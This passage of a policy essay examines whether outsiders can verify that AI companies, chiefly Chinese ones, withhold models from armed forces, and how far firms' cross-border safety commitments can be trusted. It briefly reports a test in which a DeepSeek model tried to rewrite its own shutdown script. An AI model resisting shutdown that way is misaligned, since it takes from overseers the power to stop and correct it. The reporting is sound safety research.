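A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused the inspections that would have told them apart. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in silos, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides signed limits. In contrast, peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to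 repair it or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, in which the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be hard to identify as military or civilian and highly integrated across the military and the economy, a combination they call the "dead zone". Any sign of what a military AI system is for would be hidden in its code, and no state would want to show a rival the code that also runs its other weapons and its industry. They therefore expect controls on military AI to fail even between rivals who both want them.

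Their forecast extends the pattern beyond their evidence. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, a category that includes most military AI, and only five of the technologies they studied are in the dead zone. One of the five, biotechnology, is covered by a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing it, so this exception is not very reassuring.

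The missile case is more hopeful, because the superpowers made their missiles easier to verify by choosing where to put them. A government could likewise keep its military AI in separate, declared data centres, but military-civil fusion encourages the military and civilian firms to share suppliers and infrastructure. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the difficulty of telling military from civilian use depends on the country as well as the technology. The more firmly a state directs its companies, and the more its civilian and defence industries overlap, the harder it is for foreigners to tell what a technology is for. Kot argues that this is why American export policy changed. From the 1990s Washington approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen the PLA. As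 officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they moved towards restricting the whole country, most visibly with the advanced chip controls of October 2022. Kot studies only one case, and growing rivalry could explain much of the same change. But if the argument is even partly right, fusion has hurt Chinese firms that want nothing to do with the PLA, because foreigners have stopped trying to identify them.

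### What inspectors learn besides the answer

A state that is not secretly arming may still refuse inspection, because inspectors could also learn things that would help their side win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is why few arms control agreements exist, even though arms races are expensive for both sides and a state could prove it was not arming by letting the other side look. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and often no level of monitoring does both.

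Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Suppose one state has promised not to arm. If it tries in secret, let λ be the chance that it succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let G be what the state gains from being newly armed rather than caught, k the cost of trying, and S the most that the other side can offer as a reward for keeping the deal. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the promise holds when

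[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 20 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, the temptation is 8. If satellites detect one attempt in ten, the expected loss is 0.19 × 20 = 3.8, so the state cheats. If inspectors detect half of all attempts, the expected loss is 0.55 × 20 = 11, so the state does not cheat.

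But besides changing τ, inspectors may learn where to aim a strike or whom to recruit for a coup. If that knowledge is worth more to the inspecting state than the deal, it will abandon the deal once it has the knowledge, so the other state never lets inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons to hide, but he obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he believed that Washington would use them to overthrow him. The obstruction convinced outsiders that he had such weapons and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

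An American inspector checking whether a Chinese laboratory was serving the PLA would want customer lists, source code and access to the servers, which together hold most of what a competitor would like to steal. A refusal would therefore not show that the laboratory was serving the PLA, and an American laboratory would have the same objection to a Chinese inspector. Both sides would object more strongly to inspections of a military data centre, because an attacker could target its location and power supply.

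### Why counting works for uranium

Nuclear inspection is the model that writers on AI cite most often. It aims to detect diversion, the transfer of civilian technology to a prohibited military use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may run reactors and fuel plants if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes missing.

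Nuclear inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 96, then 9 kilograms are missing, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The method has limits even for nuclear material. A 1 percent error in measuring a tonne of plutonium is 10 kilograms. Iraq also built a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared. The agency has since sought wider access and now also uses environmental samples and satellite images.

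Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted all this because nuclear technology has few uses. A visitor to an enrichment plant learns very little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets but also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack.

Bookkeeping can't detect a transfer of software because copying removes nothing. A developer that gives the PLA its model weights still has the original, so an inspector who compares the stock before and after will find nothing missing. Weights are also easier to move than plutonium, because a copy of a large model fits on a few disks and needs no shielded containers.

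Inspectors also can't recognise a military model by examining it. When a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz. There is no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers are learning to read the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods don't yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

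Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because the same chemicals go into pesticides, plastics and nerve agents. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals by purpose, permitting them for industry, medicine and research. Member states declare the plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to check whether each plant's equipment and records match its declaration. Vaynman and Volpe describe how companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. A state under inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose.

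The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. They could tell because chemical weapons leave traces in soil and in victims' blood. A strike looks the same from the ground whether a model or an officer chose the target, so even an investigation after the attack might not show that anyone had broken a rule on AI.

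### Counting chips instead

Chips are physical objects that can't be copied like weights, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that states could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore count computing power. They mainly aim to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerously capable model, which is a different problem from keeping an existing model away from an army.

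Outsiders' ability to detect AI computing depends mostly on its scale. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can detect most sites with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because these need some 10 megawatts of electricity and unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and a 100-chip site fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the four smaller ones. Finding the large sites would also not account for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far have no traceable owner.

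The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would fit into two servers. No proposed satellite search would find them.

The tools that outsiders have, or might build, differ in whether they reveal computing power or what it is for:

| Tool | Computing power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Sometimes, if the notice lists hardware | Yes, for unclassified purchases |
| US end-use checks | Yes, for American exports | Partly, on the day of the visit |
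| Chip location checks | Yes, but only where the chip is | No |
| Workload checks | Yes | Seldom |
| Attested computing | Yes, including which model ran | Only what the code shows |
| On-site inspectors | Yes | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they work with the hardware | Yes |

Procurement records are the best public evidence of a purchase's purpose because the buyer states it. But the PLA chooses whether to publish them, and it could classify more of them if a treaty or blacklist relied on these records.

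In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether licensed goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China they have to arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce, which can delay them. In October 2022 Washington announced that a company could go on a warning list if its government blocked a check for 60 days, and on the main trade blacklist after 60 more. Two months later it took about two dozen Chinese companies off the warning list after successful checks, so pressure can produce access. But the checks cover American goods, not Chinese models, and a cloud company whose chips pass inspection can later rent them to a PLA contractor.

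A server at a known place can check how far away a chip is by timing its reply. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. This would expose a chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, but it could not tell a civilian data centre from a military base in the next district. The Chinese authorities also distrust location checks. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access points, after American politicians had proposed compulsory location tracking.

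Workload checks compare what a data centre's operator claims it is doing with physical evidence, such as its power use or the data passing between its chips. Verifiers might also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. The 2026 paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, but leaves it to others to determine whether a job was allowed. Judging a job's purpose is harder than measuring its activity, because translating a restaurant menu and translating an intercepted radio message put much the same load on a chip. Baker and colleagues add that small jobs can go undetected within the margin of error of power sensors.

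Attested computing comes closest to identifying the model itself. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can then confirm that the chip ran a particular model with a particular filter, without seeing users' questions. A developer could use this to prove that its service blocks requests for help with targeting. The proof would cover only the machines that took part, and a PLA unit with its own copy of the weights would not take part. Foreigners would also have to trust the chip's maker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each build part of the checking hardware, so that neither could cheat alone.

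Aarne and Petrie also consider putting such hardware into weapons, so that a state could prove its drones need human approval, but they call the idea speculative. A state could stop the verification at any time, or swap in an unrestricted chip when war began. They also doubt that a chip alone could identify military use, since it can hardly detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is "dropping packages or bombs".

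Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access for inspectors can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. The main limitation is labour, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), because inspectors cannot always be everywhere. Unlike sensors, inspectors can ask questions, such as who a customer is and why two engineers spent a month away from the office. People may lie in reply, but inspectors can catch a lie more easily when several people have to tell it.

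Whistleblowing works for a similar reason. Suppose each person who knows of a secret contract has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If ten people know, it is under 10 percent. A secret training project needs hundreds of people, but a few can hand over weights or strip a model's safeguards for a cyber unit. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that whistleblowers would reliably catch small-scale use. The 1 percent figure is probably too high for China, given its secrecy laws and the travel limits on some AI staff.

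In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and concedes that some are not ready for use. Nearly all such methods work better on a large, declared project than on a small, hidden one, and the PLA's use of a commercial model is likely to be small and hidden. The promise most relevant to a foreign customer is that the firm does not serve the military, and the useful methods for checking it rely on people inside the company.

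### Evaluators inside the laboratories

American developers began giving outside evaluators this kind of access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

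These evaluators are there to assess the dangers of building advanced models, such as a model escaping control or speeding up AI research. Neither company has presented the arrangement as an audit of its customers. The evaluators also could not have learned what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, which Anthropic could not see either.

The arrangement still bears on military supply because it shows what a company will let outsiders see and report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, since many risks depend on how the company behaves. Whether a company keeps a promise not to serve an army also depends on its behavior, and no test of Qwen could reveal whom Alibaba's engineers had helped.

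METR's reports on Anthropic also show Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between access and secrecy, even though an American company had invited in an American nonprofit. Under older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company could veto publication or cut any part, but it cut nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

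METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An inspector of military ties would need at least the same right, so that readers could tell whether a report had been censored.

Chinese developers have apparently announced nothing comparable. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies publish, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3, but these tests measure what a model can do, not who gets help using it. Chinese regulators examine chatbots before release, largely to check that they avoid politically forbidden answers. Because these regulators answer to the Party, which also controls the army, they could not reassure foreigners that companies were withholding AI from the army.

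A private evaluator in China would face serious risks. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. An evaluator who found evidence of secret PLA work might be unable to publish it legally, so readers could not tell whether an evaluator who published nothing had found nothing. A Chinese developer could invite foreign evaluators to inspect a subsidiary abroad, but most of the engineers the PLA would want are in China. Credible inspection of even one Chinese firm would therefore probably need Beijing's consent, and so an agreement between states.

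### How much a clean inspection should count

Some invented numbers show what an inspection would add. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a firm is withholding its AI from the military and that it is supplying it in secret. Let b be the belief that the firm is withholding, and m the chance that a secret supplier gets through a check without being caught. If a firm that really withholds always passes, the belief after a clean result is

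b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × m)

Suppose an outsider is initially 50 percent confident that a firm is withholding AI from the military, and that secret supply would leave no public trace 60 percent of the time. A search of public records that finds nothing would raise that confidence to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5 percent. If an independent inspection would catch secret supply 80 percent of the time, a secret supplier would pass it only 20 percent of the time. A clean inspection would then raise the outsider's confidence to 0.625 ÷ (0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2), or about 89 percent.

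The inspection is stronger evidence because a guilty firm would probably fail it but would usually pass a search of public records. This assumes the inspection is independent of the search, yet a firm that is good at leaving no public trace is probably also good at preparing for visitors. If inspectors would catch only 40 percent of the guilty firms that left no public trace, the same clean result would raise the belief that the firm is withholding AI to about 74 percent.

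The result also depends on how likely an outsider thought withholding was before the checks. Suppose a customer starts at 5 percent, the share of Chinese AI companies assumed earlier to be principled refusers. After both checks, the customer would be only about 30 percent confident that the firm is withholding, and would need repeated inspections, or inspectors with much better access, before relying on it.

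### What states have agreed

Governments have so far agreed on principles for military AI but not on inspections. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. Their statement restricts what armed forces may do but places no duty on companies.

The promise has no verification, which would be very hard to carry out because nuclear command systems are among the most secret that either country has. It is still believable, at least for the launch decision itself, because neither leader would want to hand that decision to a machine. That reasoning doesn't apply to targeting or cyber operations, where both armed forces expect AI to give them an advantage.

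Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of agreement for technologies in the dead zone. If states cannot inspect a capability, they can set rules for behaviour and watch its effects. But a state then learns of a violation only after the damage is done. That is least tolerable for nuclear weapons, the only subject on which the United States and China have agreed.

Broader talks have moved backwards. In February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed document, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024,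 but issued no joint statement. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty in their first decade.

Nuclear verification has weakened as well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, at first because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime, the pair favour confidence-building measures, a Cold War practice in which rivals reduce risk by exchanging information without accepting limits. Washington might learn more about how the PLA uses AI from such exchanges, but a customer in Jakarta or Berlin would not learn whether a particular Chinese company had helped the PLA.

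## What this means for trusting companies' safety commitments across borders

A foreign customer who cannot tell whether a Chinese company helps the PLA may still want to rely on the company's other promises. AI developers now promise to test models before release, guard them against theft and hold back abilities that would help terrorists. If a government can override a company's refusal to serve its army, it may be able to override these promises too.

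### What the companies have promised

The main international text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Britain and South Korea announced in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025).

Each signatory committed to publishing a safety framework with thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, testing its models against those thresholds, and protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. It also committed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

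The Frontier AI Safety Commitments do not mention military use. They let companies set risk thresholds by "deployment contexts", so a company could declare that helping an army select targets is an intolerable risk, but it does not have to. Signatories should, where appropriate, consult their home governments about the thresholds and share with them details that are too sensitive to publish. Zhipu, a signatory, could therefore tell the Chinese government more about its models' dangerous abilities than it tells anyone else without breaking the commitments.

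Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, secure their data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research new risks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some of the wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments. The two texts differ mainly in that Seoul centres on red lines, while the Chinese text says more about data and infrastructure and calls for safeguards on open-source releases. The Chinese text contains no pledge to stop developing a dangerous model.

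The six commitments do not mention military use, so a company could honour all of them while selling to the PLA. One signatory was iFlytek, whose former subsidiary won more PLA AI contracts than any other nontraditional vendor in CSET's data.

Later versions have the same gap. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions, added pledges to guard against the misuse of frontier systems and to cooperate internationally. In November 2026, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a convention on AI agents. None of the eight measures listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) concerns armed forces.

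DeepSeek has gone into more detail than any of these texts. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

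- A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model can go out under standard procedures.
- A model that matches or beats the open-weight leader needs extra analysis, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- For a model that reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin below its red lines before it publishes the weights.

The lowest tier's ceiling rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. The policy also covers distribution only through DeepSeek's own online services and public downloads, so it would not cover a private transfer to a military laboratory.

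### What AI law says about armies

Companies that exclude military use from their safety commitments are following lawmakers' example. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever makes them, but a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must still comply. The Act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

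China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They contain no military exemption, but they apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model on a closed PLA network or a company's internal system. Two broader statutes, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, so the military writes its own rules on both.

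A European hospital that buys a Chinese model can expect some legal protection for its own use of it, but neither European nor Chinese law gives the hospital any assurance about what the developer does for the PLA.

### Which promises a state can override

The promises differ in who could break them and in whether the state would want them broken.

| Promise | Who could override it | Does the home state want it kept? | What an outsider could see |
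|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The company; officials could have parts removed | Usually, since it costs little and helps exports | The document, but little about whether the company follows it |
| Test before release | The company, if it is in a hurry | Yes, for products the public uses | Any published results; anyone can retest an open-weight model |
| Protect the weights | The home state, by an order or by taking the servers | Yes against foreign spies, no against itself | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public |
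| Limit dangerous capabilities | The home state, by asking for an unrestricted version | Yes for the public; seldom for its own forces | What the public model can do |
| Pause development | The company, if rivals carry on; the state, if it fears falling behind | Seldom | Announcements and late releases |
| Refuse military customers | The home state | No | Almost nothing, unless the company refuses in public |

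State power does little to undermine the promises in the first two rows, because officials have no obvious reason to forbid a company to test a chatbot or publish a policy. Chinese companies have still been slow to show that they keep such promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their pledges, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

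The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match results to only 31 releases, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. Without published results, customers can't tell which companies test their models. The figures don't prove that any company broke the December 2024 commitments, because some of the models were released earlier, the companies may have tested in private, and the commitments require testing but not publication.

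A company's promise to protect its model weights is more credible against foreign spies than against its own government. Beijing and Washington both want their developers to keep out foreign spies, so a company that spends heavily on security has its government's support. But those security measures do not protect the weights from the government itself. The Seoul commitments include protecting unreleased weights, while the Chinese commitments cover data and infrastructure but do not mention weights.

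MiniMax offers the clearest example of a limit on dangerous capabilities that applies to some users and not others. In December 2026 it released M4, an open-weight model that it said could break some modern encryption schemes and find serious unknown flaws in widely used software. It restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax did not say which institutions would qualify. They may be purely civilian, or they may include universities that also do defence research. The restriction would stop a foreign criminal from downloading those abilities, but a PLA unit might still get them through a partner at a qualifying university.

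Safeguards on a hosted service also don't carry over when someone downloads the model. ChinaTechNews reported that in tests by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. DeepSeek now says it will test models without those filters before publishing weights, which is an improvement for everyone who runs the models, including soldiers.

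Companies have less support from their governments for pausing than for any other promise. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, an analyst at the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

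Some companies have slowed AI development. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI said in November it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. A shortage of chips could equally explain a two-month delay, so outsiders largely have to rely on the companies' explanations.

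### Should one weak promise discredit the others?

A sceptic can argue that a company that cannot refuse its army cannot be trusted on safety at all. Every safety promise concerns who can use a model and in what form, and officials can undo it if they can demand the weights, an unfiltered version, or the engineers who know how to remove the filters. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company that must hide its military work cannot publish a complete account of the models it runs. Its safety framework might describe every public model accurately and omit the most dangerous one.

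Safety work can also be a source of weapons for the state. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's system shares these reports with bodies that include the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Reports meant to help fix software therefore also show spies its flaws. Reports on AI models could have the same effect, because a developer that reports that its model is good at hacking also tells the state which model to ask for. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said that frontier AI regulation does not require regular adversarial testing and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely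 reporting to the government".

A milder version of the same objection applies to the United States. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as voluntary, contested and incomplete. American agencies that run such tests would also learn which models are best at cyberattacks.

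But the sceptic's conclusion is too broad. When a state wants the same thing as a company's customers, its power over the company is a reason for more trust. Governments don't want terrorists to use chatbots to make viruses, for example. Customers can likewise trust a bank with their savings even though it must open its books to the tax office, because the tax office doesn't want the savings to disappear.

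The earlier condition for keeping a promise, R + p·S < d·H, shows why. If the state wants the promise kept, the expected punishment p·S moves to the other side, and the company keeps its word when

R < d·H + p·S

Suppose a company would gain 30 by skipping a test for biological risks and launching early. It would lose 200 if outsiders found out, but the chance of that is 10%, so the expected loss is 20 and it skips the test. Now suppose the state would also punish skipping, with a 20% chance of a penalty of 100. The expected loss rises to 40, so the company runs the test. If the same state instead wanted the test skipped, running it would mean an expected loss of 50 (the 30 gain forgone plus an expected penalty of 20), compared with 20 for skipping it.

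Some evidence suggests that Beijing wants certain safety promises kept. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building a benchmark to evaluate models for problems such as data leaks and false answers. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of using it in biology. Singer points out that the think tank that announced the December 2024 commitments belongs to the industry ministry, and that an earlier pledge from the same alliance became a foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Firms therefore take a risk if they ignore a promise that the ministry may soon turn into law.

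Because that ministry has ties to the defence industry, its backing does not reassure a customer worried about the PLA. A state can also define threats in its own way. China's Counterterrorism Law of 2015 includes advocacy as well as acts in its definition of terrorism, and obliges internet companies to help the police with decryption. A company that promised to keep its model from terrorists, and relied on officials to identify them, might well end up keeping it from dissidents.

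Foreign customers have more reason to trust a company's safety commitments on biological weapons and ordinary crime, where they and governments mostly agree, than on hacking, where armies and spies want the skills that the company promises to suppress. A bank in Frankfurt could reasonably believe that DeepSeek will try to keep its models' strongest hacking abilities out of a public download, and still plan its defences assuming that Chinese state hackers have them.

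### Promises that companies dropped by themselves

Companies also abandon promises without a government order. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses along with weapons development. That month the company rewrote the policies and removed the phrase. It did not announce the change as a reversal, and readers learned of it when The Intercept, an American news site, compared the two versions. OpenAI said some national security uses fitted its mission, such as its cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency. By December it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

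OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies still prohibit developing or using weapons and require the company's approval for national security or intelligence work. The armed forces negotiate their own terms, as they did for the classified agreement of February 2026. OpenAI says that agreement has limits much like the two that Anthropic defended.

Google's promise was more specific and lasted longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It never promised to refuse military customers, and said it would keep working with them in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

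In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but rules out no particular use. Ten months later the Pentagon put Gemini on its AI platform for staff.

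Neither company had received a public threat like the one the Pentagon later made to Anthropic. Revenue, competition and a change in what American technology companies considered respectable were likelier causes. DeepSeek and Zhipu also dropped the military bans from their model licences, probably for commercial reasons. A foreign customer who worries only about state orders will overlook the risk that a company drops its commitments voluntarily. That risk is at least as great for an American company as for a Chinese one, because the American company has more freedom to change its mind.

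Even a company that keeps one promise despite serious consequences may loosen another. In February 2026, the month in which it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped a commitment to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an American nonprofit, recommends that the company reverse a change in version 3.0. It also says that the big developers' safety frameworks "have weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. Yet Anthropic postponed its next training run that autumn, after it had withdrawn the promise. Written commitments are evidently a poor guide to what a company will do, since it may do less than it promised or more.

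Most of these promises were easy to withdraw because they weren't binding commitments to anyone. A customer can get a firmer commitment from a contract, enforceable in its own courts, that requires the developer to give, say, a year's notice before changing its safety rules. In Europe, the AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fine would be hard to collect from a Chinese company with no assets in Europe, but one that wanted European customers would have a reason to comply, whatever it thought of its own voluntary pledges. The Act would not give that company a reason to refuse to work with the PLA.
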